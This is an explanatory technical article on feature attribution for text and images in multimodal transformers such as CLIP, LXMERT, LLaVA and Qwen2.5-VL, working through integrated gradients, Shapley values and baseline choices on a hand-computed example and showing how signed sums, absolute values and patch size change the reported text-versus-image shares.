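# Feature attribution for text and images in multimodal transformers, and how aggregation changes its meaning

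## What attribution scores are and where they get combined

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number that stands for its contribution to that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a model F, an input x with n parts and a reference input x′ as a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses the term "local feature attribution" because each list applies to only one prediction. A second photograph, or a second question about the same photograph, needs its own list.

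The example used throughout comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes a photograph of three people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. One of its sample questions is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" Suppose a vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input, answers "SUV". An attribution for that answer has one number for each piece of the question and each piece of the photograph. The word "vehicle" and the area around the car might get large positive numbers, and a suitcase might get a negative one if its presence made "van" more likely.

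A large photograph has over a thousand such numbers, so researchers add or average them before drawing conclusions, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

### From a photograph and a question to tokens

Transformers are neural networks that process a sequence of vectors. Their main operation is attention, in which each position in the sequence takes in a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match.

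A tokenizer cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one, its embedding. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of H × W pixels into square patches of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. They list the colour values of each patch, multiply the list by a learned matrix to get an embedding, and add a second vector that encodes the patch's position. A 224 × 224 photograph with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 embeddings. The transformer then processes these embeddings the same way it processes those of text tokens.

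### Three designs for joining text and image

CLIP processes image patches and words separately and combines them only in a final dot product. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs. Each encoder outputs one vector for its whole input. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, takes their dot product and multiplies it by a learned factor of at most 100 to get a similarity score for the pair. CLIP cannot write an answer, so a user with the car-park photograph would have to compare the scores for captions such as "a photo of an SUV" and "a photo of a van".

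The two streams meet earlier in *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019). It runs an object detector over the image and keeps 36 detected objects, so its image tokens are regions of varying size rather than grid patches. Nine layers process the words, and five separate layers process the objects. Five more layers add cross-attention, in which each word takes in a weighted sum of the object vectors and each object takes in a weighted sum of the word vectors. For training on questions about images, Tan and Bansal drew up a table of 9,500 candidate answers. The output to explain would be the score of "SUV" in such a table.

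LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL put image and text tokens into one sequence. In LLaVA, Liu and colleagues pass the image through CLIP's image encoder, then multiply the features by a matrix to give them the same number of dimensions as word embeddings. An ordinary language model processes the image and text tokens together and generates its answer one token at a time. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an additional compression step in Alibaba's model. The encoder works on 14-pixel patches, and a small network merges each 2-by-2 block of patches into a single token. Each image token's score therefore refers to a 28-by-28-pixel square. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the merged vectors then sit in the language model's context like any other token embeddings.

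The number of image scores depends on the model as well as on the picture. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 × 896 image becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL but 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. The newer model has larger patches but, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes, the same four-to-one merger. An image token passes through many layers of attention before it reaches the language model, so it already carries information from elsewhere in the photograph. A score for the token over the car's bonnet therefore applies strictly to the vector at that position and only loosely to those 28 × 28 pixels.

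### Logits, gradients, baselines and masking

The language model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (151,646 of them in Qwen2.5-VL), then converts all the logits together into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution can explain either the logit or the probability, and the results can differ. For example, if the photograph raised every logit by 2, the logit of "SUV" would rise but its probability would not change. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) attributes the logit of the predicted token, whereas *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) takes the probability of the next token as the model's output.

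The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. In a linear model this rate is the coefficient, and coefficient times value is a sensible measure of contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the equivalent product for deep networks, gradient times value, as a reasonable starting point, but show that it fails for functions such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it alone caused the rise. Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Its scores sum to the difference between the outputs for those two inputs, a property called completeness.

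That reference input is the baseline, and contributions are measured against it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text. Jiang and colleagues combine a black image with padding text, filler tokens that have no content. The choice of baseline affects the scores, because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the method runs on pixels with a black baseline, perfectly black paint on the SUV in the car-park photograph matches the baseline and gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it.

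Masking needs no gradients. The experimenter replaces part of the input with uninformative content, reruns the model and records the change in output. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) replaces words with a mask token and sets the pixels of image patches to zero. For LXMERT, it recomputes the image features for every masked version, because the model's image tokens are detected objects and the blacked-out patches change what there is to detect. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a masked image can look unnatural, so the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like it. Masking can also miss features that are redundant. If the bonnet alone or the rear door alone would be enough for the model to output "SUV", masking just one of them changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant.

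### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with redundancy by masking in every possible combination. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP framework on it, which gives each feature of a model's input one importance value for a particular prediction. Here the players are parts of the input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in the set S are visible. With n players, the value of player j is

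$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all players. The bracket is the change in output when j joins the set S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j.

Two players are enough to see it work. Let them be the question and the photograph, with these invented logits for "SUV":

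| Visible input | Logit of "SUV" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Question only | 3 |
| Photograph only | 2 |
| Both | 8 |

If the question comes first it adds 2, and the photograph then adds 5. If the photograph comes first it adds 1, and the question then adds 6. The question's value is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4, and the photograph's is the average of 5 and 1, which is 3. Together they make 7, exactly the rise from 1 to 8. This always holds and goes by the name of efficiency: Shapley values sum to the output with everything visible minus the output with everything masked. (The formula as printed in *MM-SHAP* omits a division by n and would double both values here. Ratios between values are unaffected.)

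Scores from masking one input at a time need not add up to the total. Hiding the photograph lowers the output by 5 and hiding the question lowers it by 6, which adds up to 11 when the total is only 7. This happens because 4 of the 7 units appear only when the question and photograph are both present. Masking either input removes all 4, so they are counted twice, whereas the Shapley value gives 2 to each input.

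The definition also ensures that players with identical effects get identical values, a player with no effect gets zero, and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each.

The division of credit between text and image depends on the attribution method and the choice of players (the units that receive credit), as well as on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, while a Shapley calculation assigns half to each variable, and they call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Now suppose a logit rises by 3 only when the question and both halves of a photograph are visible. A Shapley calculation gives the photograph 1.5 if it is a single player. If each half is a separate player, each gets 1, so the photograph's total rises to 2 even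 though the model is the same.

A set of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, so an exact calculation over 1,024 image tokens is infeasible. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore divide most images into 16 patches and test a random sample of subsets.

### Four stages of aggregation

Researchers combine numbers at up to four points between the raw scores and a published figure. The table's example uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, an 896 × 896 version of the photograph, and a gradient method that works on embeddings. A modality is one kind of input, here text or image.

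| What gets combined | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimensions | 3,584 scores per token | One score per token |
| Tokens | 1,024 image scores and a dozen or so text scores | One total per modality |
| Generated words | One set of scores for each word of the answer | One set for the whole answer |
| Samples | One result per question and photograph | One figure for the dataset |

At each stage a researcher may use a sum, a mean, a norm (the square root of the summed squares) or a sum of absolute values. Jiang and colleagues sum the signed scores across embedding dimensions, then sum the absolute values of the results across each modality's tokens. Shapley methods skip the first stage because they mask a whole token at once. At the token stage, a sum and a mean can rank the modalities in opposite orders when the input has a thousand image tokens and a dozen words.

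When an answer has several words, each generated token has its own logits and so its own attribution, and these have to be combined to explain the whole answer. *GLIMPSE* (2025) keeps only positive gradients, weights each generated token by the model's confidence in it, among other things, and merges the results into one map for the response. For generated answers, Parcalabescu and Frank rescale each output token's scores to a common range, average them across tokens, and only then remove the signs. A patch that scores +0.2 for "black" and −0.2 for "SUV" therefore averages to zero and adds nothing to the modality total, but it would count as 0.2 if they removed the signs before averaging.

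Averaging attribution scores over a dataset can hide groups of samples that differ sharply. *GrAInS* (2025), which introduces a way of steering models with attribution scores, reports how many of the highest-scored tokens in each sample were visual. The visual share was under 20% in 31.42% of samples and over 80% in 26.15%.

### Three questions about one photograph

A single number for "the image" can mean the image's net effect on the output, the total effect of its content regardless of direction, or how much the output would change without the image. In the invented logits from earlier, suppose an attribution method divides the photograph's 3 units into +6 for the patches around the car and −3 for the luggage. The net effect is the signed sum, +3. The total effect regardless of direction is the sum of absolute values, 9. Masking the photograph lowers the logit from 8 to 3, a change of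 5. All three figures are correct, and a paper could report any of them as the contribution of the image.

There are several ways to run a model "without the image." Jiang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL rate 2,082 words for concreteness on a five-point scale. The root-mean-square error against human ratings was 0.984 with no image in the input, 1.022 with random noise and 1.085 with a plain white image.

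## Integrated gradients and completeness on a model computed by hand

A formula with three inputs is enough to follow integrated gradients step by step. Let t be one text feature, such as the word "vehicle" in the question about the car-park photograph, and let v₁ and v₂ be two image patches, one on the car and one on the luggage. Each equals 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Suppose the logit for "SUV" is

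$$F(t,v_1,v_2)=2t+3v_1-3v_2+2\,t\,v_1$$

The word adds 2, the car patch adds 3 and the luggage patch subtracts 3. The last term adds 2 only when the word and the car patch are both present. The output is 4 with everything present and 0 with everything absent, so there are 4 units to divide among the inputs.

### The formula

For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

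$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature i.

In the example the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, so t, v₁ and v₂ all equal α at every point on the line. The gradient with respect to t is 2 + 2v₁, or 2 + 2α, which averages 3. The gradient with respect to v₁ is 3 + 2t, or 3 + 2α, which averages 4. The gradient with respect to v₂ is always −3. Each feature changes by 1, so the scores are 3 for t, 4 for v₁ and −3 for v₂, and they sum to 4.

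Gradient times value, taken only at the input, would give 4, 5 and −3. These scores sum to 6 because each of the two interacting features gets full credit for the 2 units they produce together. Averaging the gradient over the whole line gives each of these two features one of those units.

### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness turns a function of many inputs into a function of one. Let g(α) be the output at position α on the line. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that g(1) − g(0) equals the integral of the slope g′, and the chain rule splits that slope into one piece per feature:

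$$F(x)-F(x')=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

In the example, g(α) = 2α + 2α². Its slope is 2 + 4α, which equals the sum of the three gradients, and the integral of the slope from α = 0 to α = 1 is 4.

For the theorem, Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase function meets it and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. The function max(t, v₁) has a simpler problem. It has no gradient where t = v₁, which is true at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the scores are undefined.

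Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two conditions. F must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. A ReLU network has kinks, but a line that only crosses them satisfies the second condition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that if every ReLU is replaced with an increasingly close smooth approximation, the scores converge to those of the original network, provided almost none of the path lies on a kink.

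As a photograph darkens towards a black baseline, one of LXMERT's 36 detected objects can drop off the list and another take its place, which may make the output jump. The gradients along the path don't include this jump, so the pixel scores would no longer add up to the total change in output. A path that starts from the 36 object vectors avoids the problem.

### Different divisions of the same 4 units

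Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Scores computed along any path from the baseline to the input add up to 4, because the proof also works for curved paths. If the patches go from 0 to 1 first, while t stays at 0, together they contribute 3 − 3 = 0. When t then rises, v₁ is already present, so t gets 2 from its own term and 2 from the joint term. If t rises first instead, it gets only 2, and the 2 from the joint term goes to v₁.

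| Path and baseline | t | v₁ | v₂ | Both patches | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from all zeros | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Image first, then text | 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Text first, then image | 2 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| Straight line from t = 0, v₁ = v₂ = ½ | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂. They draw the path inside a square with one feature on each axis, so that the first feature's score is the area under the path and the second's is the area above it. In our example, with t on the horizontal axis and v₁ on the vertical, t gets 2 plus twice the area under the path. As long as neither feature ever moves backwards, t's score can be anything from 2 to 4, and the photograph's total anything from 2 down to 0. A reader who saw only the second row of the table might conclude that the model ignores the photograph, although v₁ alone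 moves the logit by at least 3.

The straight line from zeros gives the average of the two orders, 3 for the text and 1 for the image. These are also the Shapley values when the question and the photograph are the two players. The agreement depends on the form of the joint term. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features. If the last term were 2·t²·v₁, integrated gradients would split its 2 units into 4/3 for t and 2/3 for v₁, and the Shapley value would give 1 to each.

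The last row of the table changes the baseline instead of the path. If 0 is a black patch and 1 a white one, the new baseline is two mid-grey patches and no word. The model's output there is also 0, since 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Each patch now changes by half as much along the path, which halves its attribution, from 4 to 2 for v₁ and from −3 to −1.5 for v₂. The word's attribution rises by 0.5 because v₁ is already at 0.5 when t starts to increase.

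Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores account for the output itself. Both baselines in the table pass this check, so we can't use it to choose between them. A baseline that fails the check also changes the sum of the scores. With the baseline t = 0, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, where the output is 3, the scores are 4, 0 and −3, which sum to 1.

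### The axioms and the case for a straight line

Something other than completeness has to justify the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues look for it in axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. If the function does not depend on a feature at all, the feature must get zero. Other authors call the second part the dummy axiom.
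- Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. Writing the example as 2t + v₁(3 + 2t) − 3v₂ must change nothing.
- Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of functions to be the same weighted sum of their scores. The example's four terms can therefore be scored one at a time and added up.
- Symmetry applies when swapping two features never changes the function. If the two also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. In the term 2·t·v₁, taken alone, t and v₁ get one unit each.

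Integrated gradients satisfies all of these. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate implementation invariance. They replace gradients with differences between the input and a reference, and pass those differences back layer by layer. The chain rule does not hold for such differences, so the scores can depend on how the network is implemented.

Sundararajan and colleagues then make two uniqueness claims. The first is that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. The second is that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They make an exception for methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value. Later authors found counterexamples to both claims.

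Lerma and Lucas dealt with the second. Their counterexample is a path with a bend whose size depends on how much two features differ in their baseline values and in their input values. The path is straight when both pairs of values match, which is the only case the symmetry axiom covers, so symmetry holds even though the path can curve in other cases. They consider the construction artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line because of it.

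*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is also false. That claim relies on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing a project's cost among participants. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have no such restriction, and in the example v₂ lowers the output. Without the restriction, paths that double back become admissible.

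For the joint term 2·t·v₁, such a path can make a closed loop before following the straight line. On the loop, v₁ rises to 1, then t rises to 1, then v₁ falls to 0, and finally t falls to 0. This adds 2 to the score of t and subtracts 2 from the score of v₁. The straight line then adds 1 to each, so the scores are 3 for t and −1 for v₁. They still add up to 2, and all the axioms in Friedman's theorem still hold. Yet v₁ has a negative score even though raising it never decreases the function, and every further lap would move another 2 units from the patch to the word.

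To exclude this, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. With this axiom, and for functions with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the weighted averages of attributions along paths that never double back. These include integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

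Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found several sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. One adds affine scale invariance to symmetry, which requires that changing a feature's units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change any score. Rescaling every feature to start at 0 and end at 1 gives them all the same start and end values, so symmetry forces them to move in step. Undoing the rescaling then leaves a straight line. This result covers only methods that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction. Another of their results covers attribution methods in general, and replaces these axioms with the rule that divides a product's score among its features in proportion to their exponents, plus a continuity condition that extends the rule to other smooth functions.

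So the straight line is well justified for anyone who accepts one of these sets of axioms, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single attribution method is best for every purpose. The results also take the baseline as given, and a comparison of text with images depends on the baseline as much as on the path. Symmetry places little direct constraint on attributions across modalities, because a coordinate of a word embedding and an image pixel are practically never interchangeable in a trained network.

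### Words, pixels and the layers in between

In a vision-language model, the formula can be applied directly to pixel values, because a photograph at 40% brightness is still a photograph. It can't be applied directly to words, because the tokenizer turns "vehicle" into an entry number in the vocabulary, and the entry halfway between that number and the padding token's number is some unrelated word. Researchers therefore interpolate the embedding, moving each coordinate in a straight line from the baseline's value to the word's value. Completeness then applies to the attributions of all coordinates of all tokens together, so summing them within each token leaves the total unchanged.

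The proof does not require the points in between to be real words, since the layers above the embedding table accept any vector. But the gradients at those points may reveal little about how the model handles language. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) object that a straight line can pass far from every word in the vocabulary, through inputs the model was never trained on.

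The choice of baseline is also disputed. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the all-zero embedding because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, although zero is not a valid input. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the embedding of a padding token is untrained and could by chance be close to that of a meaningful word. He prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a stand-in for any word. In his tests on sentiment classifiers, integrated gradients performed much better with the mask token as baseline. Models such as GPT-2 have no mask token, so padding is used instead.

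The path must change the text and image together. Suppose a researcher instead runs it over the photograph with the question in place, then over the question with the photograph in place, and adds the scores. The first run gives v₁ = 5 and v₂ = −3, which correctly add up to the rise from 2 to 4. The second gives t = 4, which correctly accounts for the rise from 0 to 4. The combined total is 6 because both runs count the joint term. The study must also use the same output along the whole path. If it explains "SUV", it has to follow the logit of "SUV" even where another word has a higher one.

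The path can also begin partway through the model. Lundstrom and colleagues write the network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the values of some inner layer and G computes the output from them. Applying integrated gradients to G, from H(x′) to H(x), gives scores for the layer's vectors that sum to G(H(x)) − G(H(x′)), the same total as before. That total can be divided differently, because a straight line between the encoder's outputs for a black image and for the photograph generally does not correspond to any sequence of dimmed versions of the photograph.

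A related method, conductance, keeps the straight line at the input and follows the resulting curve in the inner layer's activations. Its scores over the layer also add up to the full difference in output, even though an individual neuron's activation may rise and fall along the path.

In LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, the input to the language model is a convenient place for such a cut. All image tokens and word embeddings pass through it, so scores taken there are complete. Position information may reach later layers by other routes, but completeness still holds if the baseline has the same number of tokens and the same image size, because the positions are then identical at both ends of the path.

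Completeness fails when something that varies bypasses the layer. Suppose the example's model receives the car patch twice. The first copy enters at the bottom and produces the term 3v₁, and the second enters above the layer under study and supplies the v₁ in 2·t·v₁. Scores at the layer are then t = 3, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −3. They add up to 3, one less than the change in the model's output, because they leave out the second copy's contribution.

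Qwen3-VL feeds image features into several layers of its language model, so scores at the language model's input embeddings alone are incomplete. The same is true of cross-attention designs in which successive text layers reuse one stored set of image features. LXMERT is easier to handle because its cross-attention layers update the word and object vectors in parallel, so scoring both sets at the same depth covers every path from the inputs to the output.

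One remedy is to start the path before the image features split up, at the pixels or early in the image encoder. Another is to treat every entry point as a separate input and add up the scores of all copies of a patch. Leaving the second copy at its actual value during the interpolation gives misleading scores. In the example they are t = 4, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −3, which add up to 4 and so look complete. But part of the photograph was present throughout, and the word's score includes the patch's share of the joint term.

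*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a thesis on generated explanations, examines a model with a bypass of this kind. The model, e-UG, answers a question about an image and then explains its answer in words. Its explanation generator receives features from the answering module, but in the standard version it also receives the question directly. Scores for the module's features would therefore miss whatever the explanation takes directly from the question. Ambsdorf applied integrated gradients to the input representations of the question and the image, whereas an earlier study of a similar model looked only at an intermediate representation of the image.

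### The error from a finite number of steps

A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it averages the gradients at m points. Sundararajan and colleagues use α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. In the example, this gives t = 3 + 1/m, v₁ = 4 + 1/m and v₂ = −3, which sum to 4 + 2/m. One step gives 6, the same as gradient times value. Twenty steps give 4.1, and 300 give about 4.007. Using the midpoint of each interval instead gives exactly 4 here, even with one step, because the gradients change at a constant rate along the line.

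The gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference is easy to measure, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking it on every use. They found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. For a BERT sentiment classifier on movie reviews, Enguehard measured a gap of 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250.

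A small gap does not guarantee accurate scores, since errors in different features can cancel. For the function t·v₁ − t·v₂, with the same input and baseline, the exact scores are 0, ½ and −½. A single step at the end of the line gives 0, 1 and −1. Both patch scores are twice their exact values, but the sum is still exactly right. Comparing the individual scores at two different step counts would reveal the error.

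### Other paths and other baselines

Several methods replace the straight line or the single baseline, usually to avoid inputs that look nothing like the training data. The table shows which methods remain complete and lists the example's scores for those that apply to it.

| Method | What it changes | Complete? | t, v₁, v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Moves the features with the smallest gradients first | Yes | 2, 5, −3 |
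| Blurred | Starts from a heavily blurred image | Yes, relative to the blurred image | – |
| Discretised | Passes close to real words | Yes, apart from the step error | – |
| Averaged over baselines | Repeats the straight line from several baselines | Yes, relative to the average baseline output | 3.25, 3, −2.25 |
| Sequential | Interpolates one word at a time | Only for each word separately | 4, 5, −3 |

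Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues introduced guided integrated gradients in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) to remove noise from maps of pixel scores. They noticed that irrelevant pixels can have large gradients along the straight line and build up scores that do not cancel. Their path depends on the model, because each step moves only the features whose gradients are currently smallest in absolute value. In the example, the gradients at the start are 2 for t, 3 for v₁ and −3 for v₂, so t moves to 1 first. The gradient of v₁ is then 5, so v₂ moves next and v₁ last, which is the text-first order from the earlier table.

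The method is complete and satisfies implementation invariance, but the order in which it moves the inputs depends on their units. If t ran from 0 to ½ instead of 0 to 1, with the function adjusted to match, the gradient with respect to t would start at 4. Both patches would then move before t, and the scores would change to 4, 3 and −3. The method also violates linearity, since adding another 2t to the original function lowers the score of v₁ from 5 to 3, although the new term does not contain v₁. Both effects matter when one path covers pixels and embedding coordinates, which have no common scale. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers.

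In those tests, the researchers compared the score maps with objects that people had marked in the images. On ImageNet photographs and an Inception network, the agreement (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.712 for the guided path and 0.655 for the straight one. On retinal scans, it was 0.619 for the guided path and 0.833 for the straight one. When the researchers forced the guided path to return to the straight line at 20 points, its agreement rose to 0.863. Agreement with human markings is weak evidence about what the model uses, because the model may rely on the background.

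*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) also offers a path for images, which starts from an image so blurred that it holds no information and sharpens it step by step. The scores add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the blurred version, so the total is smaller if the model's output for "SUV" is already high on the blurred image. Blurring has no obvious equivalent for a question, so a study of text and images would need a separate rule for changing the words along the path. As the image-first and text-first orders show, that rule would affect how the total is split between text and image.

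Sanyal and Ren designed their discretised path for text. The method starts from the actual word, finds a neighbouring word in embedding space, and adjusts that word's vector so that every coordinate lies between its input and baseline values. It then repeats the search from there. For a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, this reduced the average distance between the path's points and the nearest real word from 0.669 to 0.439. Completeness holds for the integral along such a path, but the computation approximates that integral by summing over a few dozen jumps between points, so extra steps reduce the error only if they make the jumps shorter. A later variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), first places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then finds a nearby word for each.

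It is unclear how much the real words help. Sanyal and Ren reported that the discretised path did better than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, measured by how much the prediction changed when they removed the highest-scored words or kept only those. Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as baseline, and the ordinary straight line did better than the discretised path. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than staying close to real words.

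Another option is to compute integrated gradients along a straight line from each of several baselines and average the scores. Lundstrom and colleagues state that these averaged scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. In the example, the black and mid-grey baselines both have output 0, and the averaged scores are 3.25, 3 and −2.25, which again add up to 4. A common choice is one black and one white image, so that black pixels, such as those showing a car's black paint, can receive nonzero scores.

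Enguehard's sequential method does not preserve completeness for the input as a whole. To score a word, it replaces only that word with the mask token and interpolates back to the original. The scores of a word's coordinates sum to the effect of restoring that word, but the scores of all the words need not sum to the effect of restoring the whole input. In the example, the scores of 4, 5 and −3 sum to 6, the same double count as with separate runs for text and image. On the BERT classifier, Enguehard measured a gap of 4.93 with 10 steps and 4.82 with 50, so the gap is not caused by using too few steps.

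The sequential method nevertheless did better than integrated gradients when Enguehard masked the highest-scored fifth of the words. The predicted probability fell by an average of 0.392 with the sequential method and 0.345 with integrated gradients. Increasing the number of steps in integrated gradients from 50 to 250 closed most of its completeness gap but raised the average fall only to 0.352.

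## Signed sums, absolute values and norms of the same scores

With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gave the worked example scores of 3 for the word "vehicle", 4 for the car patch and −3 for the luggage patch. If we add the signed scores, the text totals 3 and the image totals 1, so the text's modality share is 75%. If we take absolute values first, the image totals 7 and the text's share drops to 30%. From the same three scores, one paper could report that the model relies mostly on the question and another that it relies mostly on the photograph.

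### Signed sums and absolute mass

A modality's signed sum measures its net effect on the output. Signed sums keep completeness, so the sums 3 and 1 add up to the logit's rise from 0 to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness clearly desirable when a model's numeric output is used for more than picking the top label, as in estimating insurance premiums.

Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute mass in MM-SHAP to capture whether a token is active, regardless of which way it moves the prediction. In the example, removing the car patch lowers the logit from 4 to −1, and removing the luggage patch raises it from 4 to 7, yet the photograph's signed sum is only 1. A reader who saw only that sum could easily conclude that the model makes little use of the photograph. However, the absolute total of 10 does not correspond to any change in the model's output.

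Shares computed from signed sums also stop making sense when the two modalities' sums have opposite signs. In the table below, the luggage term is stronger and the rest of the example is unchanged.

| Luggage score | Image, signed sum | Change in output | Text share, signed sums | Text share, absolute mass | Net ÷ absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 75% | 30% | 0.40 |
| −5 | −1 | 2 | 150% | 25% | 0.17 |
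| −6.9 | −2.9 | 0.1 | 3,000% | 22% | 0.007 |
| −7.1 | −3.1 | −0.1 | −3,000% | 21% | 0.007 |

In the second row, the text's share is 150% because the photograph's is −50%. Between the third and fourth rows, one patch's score changes by 0.2 and the text's share swings from 3,000% to −3,000%, although the text's score is 3 in every row. The share swings because its denominator is the small difference between two much larger numbers.

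A few such samples can distort an average over a dataset. If the text's signed share is 75% in 99 samples and 3,000% in one, the mean is 104%. Summing each modality's totals over all samples before dividing gives a more sensible 76%, but this still fails if the dataset totals nearly cancel.

The last column of the table gives a simple check for cancellation, the size of the net total divided by the absolute total. This ratio is 4/10 for the original example. A ratio of 1 means that no scores cancelled, and a ratio near 0 means that almost all of them did, in which case a signed share means very little. Calculated separately for each modality, the ratio is 3/3 for the text and 1/7 for the image, so all the cancellation is among the image scores.

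Some studies report both signed and absolute averages. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies models that detect dementia, gives both for each word over all its occurrences. The mean signed score indicates whether the word tends to support or oppose the diagnosis, and the mean absolute score indicates how strongly it acts in either direction. With the signed mean alone, a word whose scores cancel out across its occurrences would look the same as a word that never mattered.

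A third option is to drop the negative scores, which in our example leaves 3 for the text and 4 for the image, a text share of 43%. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) scores combinations of language and image patches, sets the negative scores to zero on the grounds that researchers generally consider them unreliable, and rescales the rest to add up to one. Normalisations that kept the negative scores were worse at predicting where people look, which was the study's goal, but a patch that people ignore may still have lowered the model's output.

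### Dependence on patch size

Absolute mass depends on how finely the image is divided. Suppose one large patch v covers both the car and the luggage. Setting v₁ = v₂ = v in the example's formula gives

$$F(t,v,v)=2t+3v-3v+2tv=2t+2tv$$

Integrated gradients now gives 3 to the word and 1 to the patch. The image's signed sum is still 1, but its absolute mass has fallen from 7 to 1. The text's share of absolute mass has risen from 30% to 75%, although the model, photograph and question have not changed.

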